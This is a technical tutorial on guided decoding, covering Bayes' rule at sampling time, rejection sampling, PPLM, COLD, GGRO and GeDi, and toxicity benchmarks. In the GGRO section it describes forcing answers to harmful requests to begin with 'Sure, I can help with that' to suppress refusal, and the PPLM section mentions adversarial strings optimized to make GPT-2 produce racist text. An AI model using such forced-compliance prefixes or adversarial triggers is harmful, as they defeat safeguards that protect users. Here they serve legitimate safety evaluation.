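# Classifier-Guided Decoding: Using Bayes' Rule at Sampling Time to Control What a Language Model Writes

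## Conditioning a language model on a property of its text

Guided decoding techniques control what a language model writes without retraining it. While the model produces a text, a second component changes the probabilities of the possible next words so that the finished text is more likely to have a wanted property, such as being free of abuse, keeping to a topic or sounding formal. The best-known versions date from 2020 and 2021, when researchers tried them on GPT-2, a small model by present standards. GeDi, by Krause and colleagues, guides the model with language models trained to write text of labelled classes. *FUDGE*, by Yang and Klein (2021), uses a classifier that predicts from an unfinished text whether the finished one will have the property. Both use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new information.

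The *base model* is the language model being guided. The *attribute*, written $a$, is the property the finished text should have. The *prefix* is the prompt plus the text generated so far.

### Tokens, logits and sampling

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands of entries or more. Given a prefix, the base model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, called a *logit*. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If $\ell(v)$ is the logit of token $v$ and $x_{<t}$ is the prefix before position $t$, then

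$$P(v \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{e^{\ell(v)}}{\sum_w e^{\ell(w)}}.$$

The sampling program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the prefix and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole text $x = x_1 \dots x_n$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

Adding a constant $c$ to a token's logit multiplies that token's probability by $e^c$, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. So anyone who can edit the logits can multiply the model's probabilities by any factors, and guided decoding needs no other access to the model's output.

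Ordinary sampling already involves some editing of this kind. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu et al., 2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes the standard settings. Temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution, top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reaches a chosen threshold. These settings trade variety against predictability, regardless of what the text means. Below, $P(x)$ is the distribution the sampler draws from after these settings are applied.

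### The target distribution and rejection sampling

Suppose that $P(x)$ is available and that someone wants only texts with attribute $a$. Let $P(a \mid x)$ be the probability that a finished text $x$ has the attribute. For a strict rule ("the text is valid JSON") it is 0 or 1, and for something like politeness it can lie in between. Bayes' rule then gives the *target distribution*, which is the base model's distribution over whole texts, conditioned on the attribute:

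$$P(x \mid a) = \frac{P(x)\,P(a \mid x)}{P(a)}, \qquad P(a) = \sum_x P(x)\,P(a \mid x).$$

Sampling from the target distribution is a more demanding goal than producing acceptable text. A program that always printed the same harmless sentence would satisfy the attribute but be useless. If the base model is twice as likely to write one fully acceptable text as another, the first text must also be twice as likely under the target distribution. Yang and Klein give the example of translating Spanish into formal English, where making the output formal doesn't help if it loses the meaning of the Spanish.

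*Rejection sampling* is a very simple way to sample exactly from the target distribution. The base model writes a complete text, and we keep it if it has the attribute and otherwise discard it and start again. (If $P(a \mid x)$ is a fraction, we keep the text with that probability.) Each attempt succeeds with probability $P(a)$, so the expected number of attempts is $1/P(a)$. An attribute that holds for nine texts in ten takes 1.1 attempts on average. One that holds for one text in a hundred takes 100 on average, and about one run in twenty will need 300 or more. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that the accepted samples follow the right distribution, but nothing guarantees how many rejections come first. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) puts the acceptance rate in structured domains such as program code at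 below 1% in many cases.

Rejection sampling becomes less efficient as texts get longer. Suppose a text has 50 sentences, each of which passes with probability 0.95 independently of the others. The whole text passes only about 8% of the time, so rejection sampling needs about 13 full drafts on average. Testing and redrawing each sentence separately would require generating only roughly 5% more text. Rejection sampling also rules out showing the text to a user as the model writes it, because the test is applied only to the finished text. Both problems suggest controlling the text during writing, but this is difficult because real sentences are not independent.

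### Bayes' rule one token at a time

To sample from the target distribution from left to right, the program needs the probability of the next token given the prefix *and* given that the finished text will have the attribute. Apply Bayes' rule with the prefix held fixed:

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, a) = \frac{P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\;P(a \mid x_1 \dots x_t)}{P(a \mid x_{<t})}.$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so it only rescales the result:

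$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, a) \;\propto\; P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\;P(a \mid x_1 \dots x_t).$$

The first factor comes from the base model. The second needs care, because it is easy to misread. $P(a \mid x_1 \dots x_t)$ is not the probability that the text *so far* has the attribute. It is the probability that the *finished* text will have it, averaged over all the ways in which the base model might go on from this point:

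$$P(a \mid x_1 \dots x_t) = \sum_{x_{t+1} \dots x_n} P(x_{t+1} \dots x_n \mid x_1 \dots x_t)\;P(a \mid x).$$

With an exact second factor, the token-by-token procedure reproduces the target distribution with no error at all. To see this, multiply the adjusted probabilities along a whole text:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\,\frac{P(a \mid x_1 \dots x_t)}{P(a \mid x_{<t})} \;=\; P(x)\cdot\frac{P(a \mid x_1)}{P(a)}\cdot\frac{P(a \mid x_1 x_2)}{P(a \mid x_1)}\cdots\frac{P(a \mid x)}{P(a \mid x_{<n})}.$$

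The product *telescopes*, meaning that each numerator cancels with the next denominator. This leaves $P(x)\,P(a \mid x)/P(a)$, which is the target distribution.

The same structure appears outside the work on toxicity. Parys and colleagues record beginnings that they have found to break a rule. They then multiply each token's probability by the chance of avoiding those beginnings after the token is added, divided by the chance before it is added. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) generalizes the structure by replacing the yes-or-no attribute with a score on the finished text. The ideal guide at each prefix is then the expected future score.

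### An example with two branches

Suppose a text has two tokens. The first is A or B, each with probability 0.5. The finished text is acceptable with probability 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B. The overall probability that the text is acceptable is therefore $P(a) = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$.

Correct conditioning gives A the probability $0.5 \times 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.9$. Suppose a program instead samples the first token from the original model, then blocks any second token that would make the text unacceptable. It never produces an unacceptable text, but it still picks A and B equally often.

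| Finished text | Base model | Factor at token 1 | Factor at token 2 | Exact conditioning | Check at last token only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, acceptable | 0.45 | 1.8 | 1.11 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B, acceptable | 0.05 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| A, unacceptable | 0.05 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, unacceptable | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both acceptable rows the two exact factors multiply to 2, which is $1/P(a)$, as the telescoping proof requires. With the late check, the acceptable B text appears five times as often as it should. This can happen even when A and B are both innocent words, because the problem with B is what tends to follow it. A classifier that rated only the text so far would give both words the same score and leave the first draw at 0.5.

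Software that forces a model to produce a strict format behaves much like the late check. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, describe the usual method, which blocks a token only if no valid text could follow it. This method would block neither A nor B in the example, because each has at least one acceptable ending, however improbable the one after B may be. Exact conditioning also has to weight every candidate token by the model's own probability of eventual success, as *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) notes.

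### Why the exact factor is out of reach

The second factor took one line of arithmetic in the example, but in a real model it is a sum over every possible continuation, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with their length. One could estimate the sum by having the base model finish the text many times from each candidate token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 100 completions for each, choosing a single token would take five million completions.

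Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove that no efficient method can compute the probability of an attribute for every model, unless a large class of counting problems can also be solved efficiently. This holds even when the attribute is only that the text has a given length. For any logical formula in $m$ true-or-false variables, they construct a language model that first writes $m$ random bits, one for each variable. If the bits make the formula true, the model stops. If not, it writes one more symbol and then stops. Every next-token probability in this model is easy to compute. But the probability that the text is exactly $m$ symbols long equals the number of solutions of the formula divided by $2^m$, so computing it would give the number of solutions. Counting the solutions is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in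 #P, a class of counting problems for which no efficient general method is known.

Some conditions are easier to handle. Conditioning on a given opening is trivial, since the model starts from it. Pachet and Roy also point out that if a model's memory of the past fits into a limited number of states, as in older Markov models, standard algorithms compute the factor exactly for many constraints. Their hardness result is also only for the worst case, so it leaves open how well an approximation might do on ordinary language, where the model hasn't been built to encode a logic problem. In practice, the success of a guided decoding method depends on how well it estimates $P(a \mid x_1 \dots x_t)$, or some quantity that serves the same purpose.

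### How researchers have measured success

An evaluation has to measure how often the output has the attribute and how much of the base model's quality is preserved. To measure the first, researchers working on abusive language settled on a benchmark that Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) introduced in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took 100,000 English sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each of four bands of toxicity, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. The model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and an automatic classifier scores the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1. *Expected maximum toxicity* is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts. *Toxicity probability* is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more.

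On non-toxic prompts, GPT-2 had a toxicity probability of 0.48 and the much larger GPT-3 had one of 0.50. On toxic prompts, the figures were 0.88 and 0.87. These results describe raw pretrained models from 2019 and 2020, but later papers use the same measures for comparison. Toxicity probability is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt is toxic, so it can be high even when few continuations are. If all the prompts carried equal risk, a rate of 2.6% per continuation would produce a score of 0.48, because $1 - 0.974^{25} \approx 0.48$. Prompts differ in risk, so the true average rate was at least 2.6% and may have been much higher. At 2.6%, rejection sampling with the same classifier would need an average of only 1.03 attempts per text, so a model with a high toxicity probability may need little extra compute to correct.

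These numbers came from the Perspective API, a free online classifier from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. It rates how "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" a comment is, in a way likely to drive people out of a discussion. Gehman and colleagues compared its ratings with their own and found 88% agreement on 100 web documents (correlation 0.83), but 80% on 100 texts by GPT-2 (correlation 0.65). So the classifier was less reliable on machine-written text, which is what the benchmark uses it to judge.

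Jigsaw also retrained the classifier from time to time, which changed its scores. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, found that rescoring the models in HELM, a widely used benchmark suite, with a newer version changed their toxicity ranking. When the same team rescored the RealToxicityPrompts prompts, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%, according to Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*. Scores from papers of different years are therefore not comparable unless someone has rescored the original texts with one version.

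As of October 2026, Perspective is still running, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as its last day. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February and offers no help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues, who reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective, have released its scores for 5.9 million text snippets as a fixed reference for later comparisons.

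No single tool has inherited its place. Hartmann and colleagues go through the candidates:

- Detoxify, the most used open alternative, learned from data that Jigsaw published and so carries over Jigsaw's notion of toxicity.
- OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI may change the model behind it, which recreates the old problem.
- Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are models that anyone can download and keep fixed. They judge text against a written policy, so the results depend on whoever wrote the policy.

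All of these make systematic mistakes, and a later section covers the harm that results when such a classifier also guides the decoding. Some recent work on conditioning doesn't need a toxicity classifier. Dang and colleagues test their method on function calls and database queries, and Parys and colleagues test theirs on program inputs, molecules and database queries. A program can check whether these outputs follow the required format, so the evaluation doesn't depend on a fallible classifier, but the tests provide little evidence about attributes like politeness.

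For quality, the usual measure is *perplexity*, which expresses how surprising a text is to a language model:

$$\text{perplexity}(x) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big).$$

Researchers take low perplexity as a sign of fluency, and it can reveal damage that an attribute score misses. In the two-branch example, exact conditioning and the late check both produce only acceptable texts, but perplexity under the base model (with the logarithms averaged over samples) rises from about 1.7 with exact conditioning to 2.6 with the late check, because the late check keeps producing the improbable B text. Perplexity is a much less reliable measure of good writing. When Yang and Klein scored rhyming couplets with GPT, an older relative of GPT-2, GPT-2's couplets averaged 44 and Shakespeare's averaged 334.

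Dull, repetitive text can also have low perplexity, so papers often report *distinct n-grams* alongside perplexity. This is the number of different single words, word pairs or word triples across all samples, divided by the total number of words. It detects repetition, but random words would score very well on it. It also tends to fall as the amount of text grows, so comparisons need equal amounts of text.

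Human ratings are the check on all of these, but the volume of text makes them hard to collect. A full run of RealToxicityPrompts produces 2.5 million continuations, while Gehman and colleagues read 200 texts to test their classifier. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that new evaluations use human labels where possible, or open classifiers with calibrated scores reported alongside them.

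## Steering by the gradient of a classifier

Before GeDi and FUDGE, researchers used classifiers during generation in two main ways. They either scored each candidate for the next token and favoured the best, or calculated how to change the model's internal state to raise the classifier's score. Neither method gives the exact factor $P(a \mid x_1 \dots x_t)$ that Bayes' rule requires, and many of their problems come from what they used instead.

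### Rescoring the candidates

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Write with Cooperative Discriminators*, worked with recurrent networks, the kind of language model that came before GPT-2's design. These models wrote fluent sentences but repeated and contradicted themselves over a paragraph. The team trained four *discriminators*, which are classifiers that tell good text from bad. They covered repetition, contradiction, relevance to the context and choice of words. The program then looked for a continuation $x$ of a context $c$ with a high value of

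$$\log P(x \mid c) + \sum_k \lambda_k\, s_k(c, x),$$

where $s_k$ is the score from discriminator $k$ and $\lambda_k$ is its weight. When the scores are log-probabilities, adding them amounts to multiplying probabilities, as in Bayes' rule.

At each step the program held ten unfinished texts and extended each with the base model's ten most probable next words. It rescored all 100 candidates and sampled ten of them to carry forward. To rescore a whole vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each discriminator would have to run 50,000 times for every unfinished text. Using a short list reduces the computation, but then the discriminators can't promote a word outside the base model's top ten.

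Crowd workers compared the rescored text with the base model's own output on 100 examples each from novels and hotel reviews. They preferred the rescored text 47% of the time for both, against 32% and 34% for the base model. But when Holtzman and colleagues tried the discriminators one at a time on the hotel reviews, only the repetition discriminator improved overall quality (50% to 27%). With the relevance discriminator, the text was rated worse than the base model's (36% to 42%). The contradiction discriminator performed its own task least well, and the team suspected this was partly because its score could change only when a sentence ended. So most of the measured benefit probably came from reducing repetition, a fault of recurrent networks.

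### One step of PPLM

In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) used gradients to avoid a separate pass for each candidate. Their method, PPLM, puts a classifier on top of GPT-2's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the network computes on the way to its output. The classifier is a single layer with about a thousand parameters per attribute, compared with 345 million parameters in the version of GPT-2 they used.

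PPLM edits the model's memory of the text. For every token so far, and at each of its layers, GPT-2 stores two vectors called a *key* and a *value*. When the network processes a later token, it uses the keys to work out how much weight each earlier token should get, and the values are the information it takes from them. The past affects future tokens only through these vectors, so changing them changes everything that follows. Call the whole store $H$, and let $\Delta H$ be a correction to it that starts at zero. To write one token, PPLM does the following:

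1. It runs the base model forward to get the next-token probabilities $p$. No token has been chosen yet, so it feeds the model a blend of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. The classifier takes the average of the hidden states, including the one for this blend, and returns $\log P(a \mid x)$.
2. It runs the calculation backward to get the gradient $g$ of $\log P(a \mid x)$ with respect to $\Delta H$. The gradient gives, for every number in the store, how fast the score would rise if that number changed slightly.
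3. It takes a step in that direction, $\Delta H \leftarrow \Delta H + \alpha\, g / \lVert g \rVert^{\gamma}$, where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\gamma$ controls how far the gradient's length is evened out. It repeats the first three operations, three times in all for topics and ten for sentiment and toxicity.
4. It runs the base model forward again with $H + \Delta H$, which gives altered probabilities $\tilde p$.
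5. It samples the token from a mixture proportional to $\tilde p^{\,\rho}\, p^{\,1-\rho}$, with $\rho$ usually between 0.8 and 0.95, restricted to the ten most probable tokens.

PPLM uses two terms to keep the text close to the base model. Without such terms, the gradient soon leads to text that the classifier rates highly but no person would write. The first term, applied while computing the gradient, penalizes the *KL divergence* between $\tilde p$ and $p$, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The second is the mixture in the last step, which restrains the text only mildly. If the altered memory makes a token a thousand times more probable, then at $\rho = 0.9$ the mixture still makes it about 500 times more probable, before rescaling.

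To steer toward a topic, Dathathri and colleagues used a list of words instead of a trained classifier, and took $\log P(a \mid x)$ to be the log of the probability that the next token is on the list. This also made related words that weren't on the list more likely. In one text steered toward science, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before any listed word.

PPLM is motivated by Bayes' rule but doesn't carry out the multiplication. Its updates include no random noise and no test for accepting or rejecting a change, so its samples aren't guaranteed to follow the target distribution. The attribute score also covers the text only up to the next token. As Yang and Klein point out, PPLM optimizes greedily for that token, so it can make the error in the two-branch example.

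### How well PPLM worked

The main tests compared four variants: plain GPT-2, GPT-2 with the best samples selected by the attribute model, PPLM, and PPLM with the same selection. In the topic tests, each variant produced 420 texts from seven topics and 20 openings. In the sentiment tests, which used a classifier trained on film reviews, each variant produced 90 texts from 15 openings. Human annotators judged whether each text had the attribute and rated its fluency from 1 to 5.

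| Variant | On topic | Fluency (topic) | Right sentiment | Fluency (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| GPT-2, best samples | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| PPLM | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| PPLM, best samples | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

On topics, nearly all the improvement came from the gradient. Selection was fairly weak there because the team kept three samples out of every ten, but even a perfect judge could have reached only about 36% that way with a model that is on topic 11.1% of the time. On sentiment, steering alone did no better than picking the best of ten ordinary samples, and it lowered fluency by three quarters of a point. Steering raised the share of positive texts from 3.7% to 41.5%, but the share of negative texts only from 34.8% to 37.8%. Gradient steering seems worthwhile mainly when the base model rarely produces the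 attribute by itself, which is also when rejection sampling needs the most samples.

The team also tried multiplying each candidate token's probability by the same sentiment classifier's score for the text up to and including that token. This resembles the Bayes formula, except that the classifier judges the text so far. It did not help. Only 18.9% of the texts had the right sentiment, against 61.1% for PPLM with picking in the same comparison. Dathathri and colleagues concluded that shifting the hidden states works better than reweighting the output. But FUDGE also reweights the output, and it beat PPLM in Yang and Klein's tests, so the problem was probably the classifier. It averages over the whole text, so one more token would hardly change its score.

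To reduce toxicity, the team trained a classifier on labelled comments from Jigsaw and steered away from the toxic class. Four volunteers labelled the output. After strings that other researchers had optimized to make GPT-2 write racist text, steering reduced the share of output labelled toxic from 63.6% to 4.6%. The results for ordinary openings were much less clear. The share fell from 10% to 6% after "Asians" and from 12% to 4% after "Jews", but rose from 8% to 10% after "Blacks".

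The generated text is sensitive to guidance strength. With a step size of 0.01, the usual setting for topics, a text about potatoes steered toward science stayed readable. At 0.05 it became the word "experiment" repeated, and in some runs this happened at 0.03. The word-list objective rewards a listed word at every position, although one or two in a passage would be enough. Stopping the updates after 20 tokens greatly reduced the repetition.

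### Why PPLM failed on couplets

Yang and Klein tested PPLM on a strict task, completing a rhyming couplet in the right metre. PPLM failed on all 154 of their opening lines, as did plain GPT-2, and steering raised perplexity from 44.3 to 60.8.

PPLM's predictors for metre and rhyme were very poor. Yang and Klein hypothesize that the relevant information is hard to extract from GPT-2's last hidden layer, which is the input to PPLM's classifiers. This is plausible, because stress and rhyme depend on how words sound, and GPT-2 learned from written text. If a classifier can't recognize a rhyme, its gradient can't steer the model toward one, however many updates are made. FUDGE's predictors take the text itself as input, so they don't depend on what that layer encodes. The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, though. PPLM also optimizes only for the next token, which would hurt it in a task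 that requires planning ten syllables ahead.

### Revising a whole text at once

Some constraints make writing from left to right awkward. To fill the gap in "The ___ has eight legs", a program has to take account of words that come after the gap. Qin, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *COLD Decoding*, start from a rough draft of the entire text and revise all positions together. They define a distribution over whole texts,

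$$p(x) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i f_i(x)\Big),$$

where each $f_i$ measures how well the text meets one requirement. One function measures fluency under the base model. Another measures how probable a given ending becomes after the text, and a third counts overlaps with required words. The negative of the weighted sum is called the *energy*, $E$. All of these functions apply to a complete draft, so COLD never has to estimate from a prefix how the text will turn out.

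The difficulty is that gradients need quantities that can change by small amounts, and words can't. COLD therefore works with a "soft" text $\tilde x$, in which every position holds a full list of logits, in effect a blend of words. It improves the blend by *Langevin dynamics*, which means repeatedly stepping downhill in energy and adding random noise $\epsilon$:

$$\tilde x \leftarrow \tilde x - \eta\, \nabla E(\tilde x) + \epsilon.$$

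With enough steps and a suitable schedule for the step size $\eta$ and the noise, the samples converge to the distribution that the energy defines. MuCoLa, another method from 2022, runs the same kind of process on token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens inside the model) instead of logits.

The convergence result applies to soft texts, which must still be converted into words. Taking the token with the highest logit at each position often gave clumsy sentences, so Qin and colleagues take the base model's most probable tokens at each position and choose the one with the highest logit in the soft text. This restores fluency, but the output no longer follows the target distribution. COLD also requires the length of the text to be set in advance.

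In one test, the task was to write what happened between the beginning and the end of a story. Human raters gave COLD 2.96 for overall coherence, compared with 2.87 for DELOREAN, an earlier gradient method, and 2.70 for a base model that used only the beginning. COLD's text fitted the ending better than DELOREAN's (3.06 against 2.83) but the beginning slightly worse (4.00 against 4.23). These gains are small given that COLD recomputes the whole draft at every step.

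Soft text is still a problem with newer models. In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, Lin and Zhang (2026) tested SEA, a 2025 method that applies Langevin dynamics to the logits of a finished answer and then has the base model clean up the result. The gradients come from a *reward model*, which scores the quality of an answer. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, SEA lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, from 39.5% to 30.7%. Lin and Zhang attribute such losses to incoherent text from the altered logits, which a weak base model can't repair.

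### Reward gradients at a few positions

Lin and Zhang's own method, Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization (GGRO), keeps the reward gradient but uses it sparingly. The base model writes normally, always taking its most probable token, until it reaches a point where it is uncertain. The measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the next-token distribution,

$$H = -\sum_v P(v \mid x_{<t}) \log P(v \mid x_{<t}),$$

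and the usual threshold of 1.5 corresponds to an even choice among four or five tokens, if the logarithms are natural. Each such point ends one segment and begins another. GGRO computes the gradient of the reward for the segment just written and uses it to pick a different opening token, one that should lead to a higher reward. The base model then writes the segment again from that "nudging" token. After up to eight versions, the program keeps the one with the highest reward and moves on. In a test on 100 harmful requests, about 10% of the tokens were nudges.

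The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the safety test, each answer to a harmful request had to begin with "Sure, I can help with that", which makes refusal less likely. A safety classifier then counted the harmful answers. In the table, "best of 64" means the model wrote 64 answers and the reward model chose one.

| Method | Harmful answers | MMLU-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 54.0% | 44.1% |
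| SEA | 42.2% | 49.9% |
| Best of 64 | 34.3% | 52.5% |
| GGRO without the gradient | 38.0% | 52.9% |
| GGRO | 26.2% | 54.0% |

In the fourth row, the base model supplies the alternative segments by ordinary sampling. Harmful answers fell by 28 points, 16 from choosing among segments and 12 from the gradient. On MMLU-Pro the gradient adds 1.1 points, or about two of the 210 questions, so nearly all of that improvement comes from selection. As with PPLM, gradients help most when good answers are rare, which is the case after a forced "Sure".

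Lin and Zhang also found that GGRO benefits more from extra computing time than best-of-$N$ sampling does. Best-of-$N$'s accuracy on MMLU-Pro eventually fell as $N$ grew, even though the reward kept rising, because a larger pool contains more wrong answers that the reward model overrates. GGRO's accuracy kept improving up to eight versions per segment.

To get this stability, GGRO gives up on sampling from the target distribution. It takes the most probable token, the strongest nudge and the best-scoring segment, so it searches for high reward without preserving the base model's relative probabilities. When Lin and Zhang drew the nudging tokens at random in proportion to the gradient-based probabilities, accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a science quiz, fell from 95% to 89%, and the text was often incoherent. The method also works less well when it nudges too rarely. With a threshold of 2.0, nudges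 fell to 6.3% of tokens and harmful answers rose from 26% to 38%. Results also depend on the models. With the 3B model and a weaker reward model, harmful answers fell only from 67.8% to 59.4%, about one percentage point better than the best competing method.

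## GeDi: using two class-conditional language models as a classifier

Holtzman and colleagues rescored only a short list of candidates, because each one needed its own pass through the classifier. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2021) scores the whole vocabulary in two passes. Its guide is a small language model trained on labelled text. A language model gives a probability for every possible next token in a single pass, so running the guide once under each of two labels and comparing the probabilities classifies all the tokens at once.

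### Class-conditional language models

A *class-conditional language model* learns to write text of a labelled class. Each training text has a *control code* $c$ in front of it, which names the class, and the model learns to predict every token from the code and the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is then

$$P_\theta(x \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c).$$

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained *CTRL*, a model of this kind with 1.63 billion parameters, on 140 GB of text. It has around 50 codes, by Dathathri and colleagues' count, and most of them name the source of the text, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a particular Reddit forum. Given the opening "A knife" and the code for horror, CTRL wrote "A knife handle pulled through the open hole in the front." With the code for reviews, it wrote "A knife is a tool and this one does the job well."

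The same model can work as a classifier. By Bayes' rule, $P(c \mid x) \propto P(x \mid c)\,P(c)$, so the code that makes a text most probable is the best guess at its class. Keskar and colleagues used this to find which part of the training data a sentence most resembled, though a single character could change the result. The top match for "Global warming is a lie." was a forum for unpopular opinions, but without the full stop it was a forum for simple explanations. GeDi uses the same Bayes' rule calculation.

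In a class-conditional model, a code carries everything its training texts have in common, so a model that learned positive sentiment from film reviews tends to write film reviews. GeDi avoids this problem by leaving the writing to the base model and using the class-conditional model only to classify tokens.

### Two passes for the whole vocabulary

GeDi needs a code $c$ for the wanted class and a code $\bar c$ for its opposite. At each position the guide reads the prefix twice, once after each code, and each pass gives a probability for every token $v$. If the two classes are equally common in the training data, Bayes' rule gives

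$$P_\theta(c \mid x_{<t}, v) = \frac{P_\theta(x_{<t} \mid c)\,P_\theta(v \mid x_{<t}, c)}{P_\theta(x_{<t} \mid c)\,P_\theta(v \mid x_{<t}, c) + P_\theta(x_{<t} \mid \bar c)\,P_\theta(v \mid x_{<t}, \bar c)}.$$

The program already has the probabilities of the prefix from earlier steps, so after the two passes it needs only a few arithmetic operations per token. As *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) points out, GeDi therefore doesn't have to limit scoring to the base model's top few candidates, as FUDGE does. The guide and the base model must share a vocabulary so that their probabilities refer to the same tokens.

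The program then multiplies the base model's probabilities by the class probabilities, raised to a power $\omega$:

$$P_\omega(v \mid x_{<t}, c) \;\propto\; P(v \mid x_{<t})\;P_\theta(c \mid x_{<t}, v)^{\omega}.$$

The exponent $\omega$ is the *guidance strength*. Setting it to 0 leaves the base model's distribution unchanged, and setting it to 1 gives Bayes' rule. Krause and colleagues use values above 1 to steer the text more strongly toward the wanted class.

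The GeDi paper illustrates the classification with the prefix "The party was" and a guide trained on film reviews. The table starts from the paper's numbers and adds made-up base probabilities for a four-word vocabulary. It assumes the prefix is equally likely under both codes.

| Next word | Guide, positive code | Guide, negative code | Class probability | Base model | Result at $\omega=1$ | Result at $\omega=4$ |
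|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| amazing | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| awful | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.11 | 0.0004 |
| cinematic | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| okay | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.26 |

For "amazing" at $\omega = 1$, the product is $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. The four products add up to 0.38, so its new probability is $0.09/0.38 \approx 0.24$. "Okay" is still the most likely word, because the base model gave it a high probability and the guide's score for it is neutral. At $\omega = 4$, "amazing" becomes more likely than "okay", and the probability of "awful" falls almost to zero.

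Because the guide was trained on film reviews, it gives "cinematic" the highest probability of the four. But this probability is the same under both codes, so it cancels and the class probability is 0.5. This cancellation lets GeDi learn sentiment from film reviews and apply it to other kinds of text.

### Whether this is the right probability

In principle, a class-conditional model can give the probability that the *finished* text will have the attribute, because its labels apply to whole texts. The probability it gives a prefix under code $c$ covers every way texts of that class continue from that prefix. In the earlier example, where token A leads to an acceptable text nine times in ten and B one time in ten, a guide trained on the base model's own labelled output would learn to give A a probability of 0.9 under the "acceptable" code and 0.1 under the other. The class probability for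 A would then be 0.9, the correct value.

But Krause and colleagues didn't train their guides on the base model's output. A guide trained on film reviews estimates how a film review with a given beginning would turn out, but GPT-2 may continue that beginning quite differently.

Raising $\omega$ above 1 also moves the output away from the target distribution. For a whole number $\omega$, the power $P(a \mid x)^\omega$ is the probability that $\omega$ independent judges would all find the attribute in the text. If the attribute is a strict rule, the extra judges don't change which finished texts pass, but applying the exponent at every token still changes the output. With exact class probabilities and $\omega = 4$, the share of texts beginning with B in the example falls from the correct 10% to about 0.015%. Every text is acceptable in either case, so the stronger guidance only reduces variety.

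Raising the exponent can also make the text less fluent, an effect *Air-Decoding* (2023) describes as "attribute collapse". The sampler draws more tokens that suit the attribute but are improbable under the base model. The paper's method adjusts the guide's distribution before applying the exponent, which kept the text fluent even when the exponent was high.

### The algorithm step by step

GeDi keeps two *running likelihoods*, the probabilities of the text so far under $c$ and under $\bar c$. Both start at 1. To write the token at position $t$, it does the following:

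1. It runs the base model on the prefix to get $P(v \mid x_{<t})$ for every token $v$.
2. It runs the guide on the same prefix after each of the two codes.
3. For each code and every token, it multiplies the running likelihood by the guide's probability for that token, then takes the $t$-th root.
4. It divides the result for $c$ by the sum of the results for $c$ and $\bar c$. This is the class probability.
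5. It multiplies the base model's probabilities by the class probabilities to the power $\omega$ and rescales them to sum to 1.
6. It removes the tokens with the lowest class probabilities, by a rule explained below, and picks a token from the rest.
7. It multiplies each running likelihood by the guide's probability for the chosen token under that code.

Krause and colleagues added the root in the third step to Bayes' rule because the plain formula often gave every candidate a class probability of almost exactly 1 or 0 later in the generated text, which left the guide with no useful signal.

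An example from *GeDi*, Salesforce's blog post introducing the method, helps explain why. For the sentence "It was amazing, I loved it!", the average negative log-probability per token is 2.4 under the positive code and 2.9 under the negative one. Over eight tokens, the difference of 0.5 per token adds up to log-odds of 4 for "positive", a probability of 0.98. At the same rate, 40 tokens would give log-odds of 20. Using the numbers in the table, adding "awful" would lower them by only 2.2, and the class probability would still be above 0.9999999.

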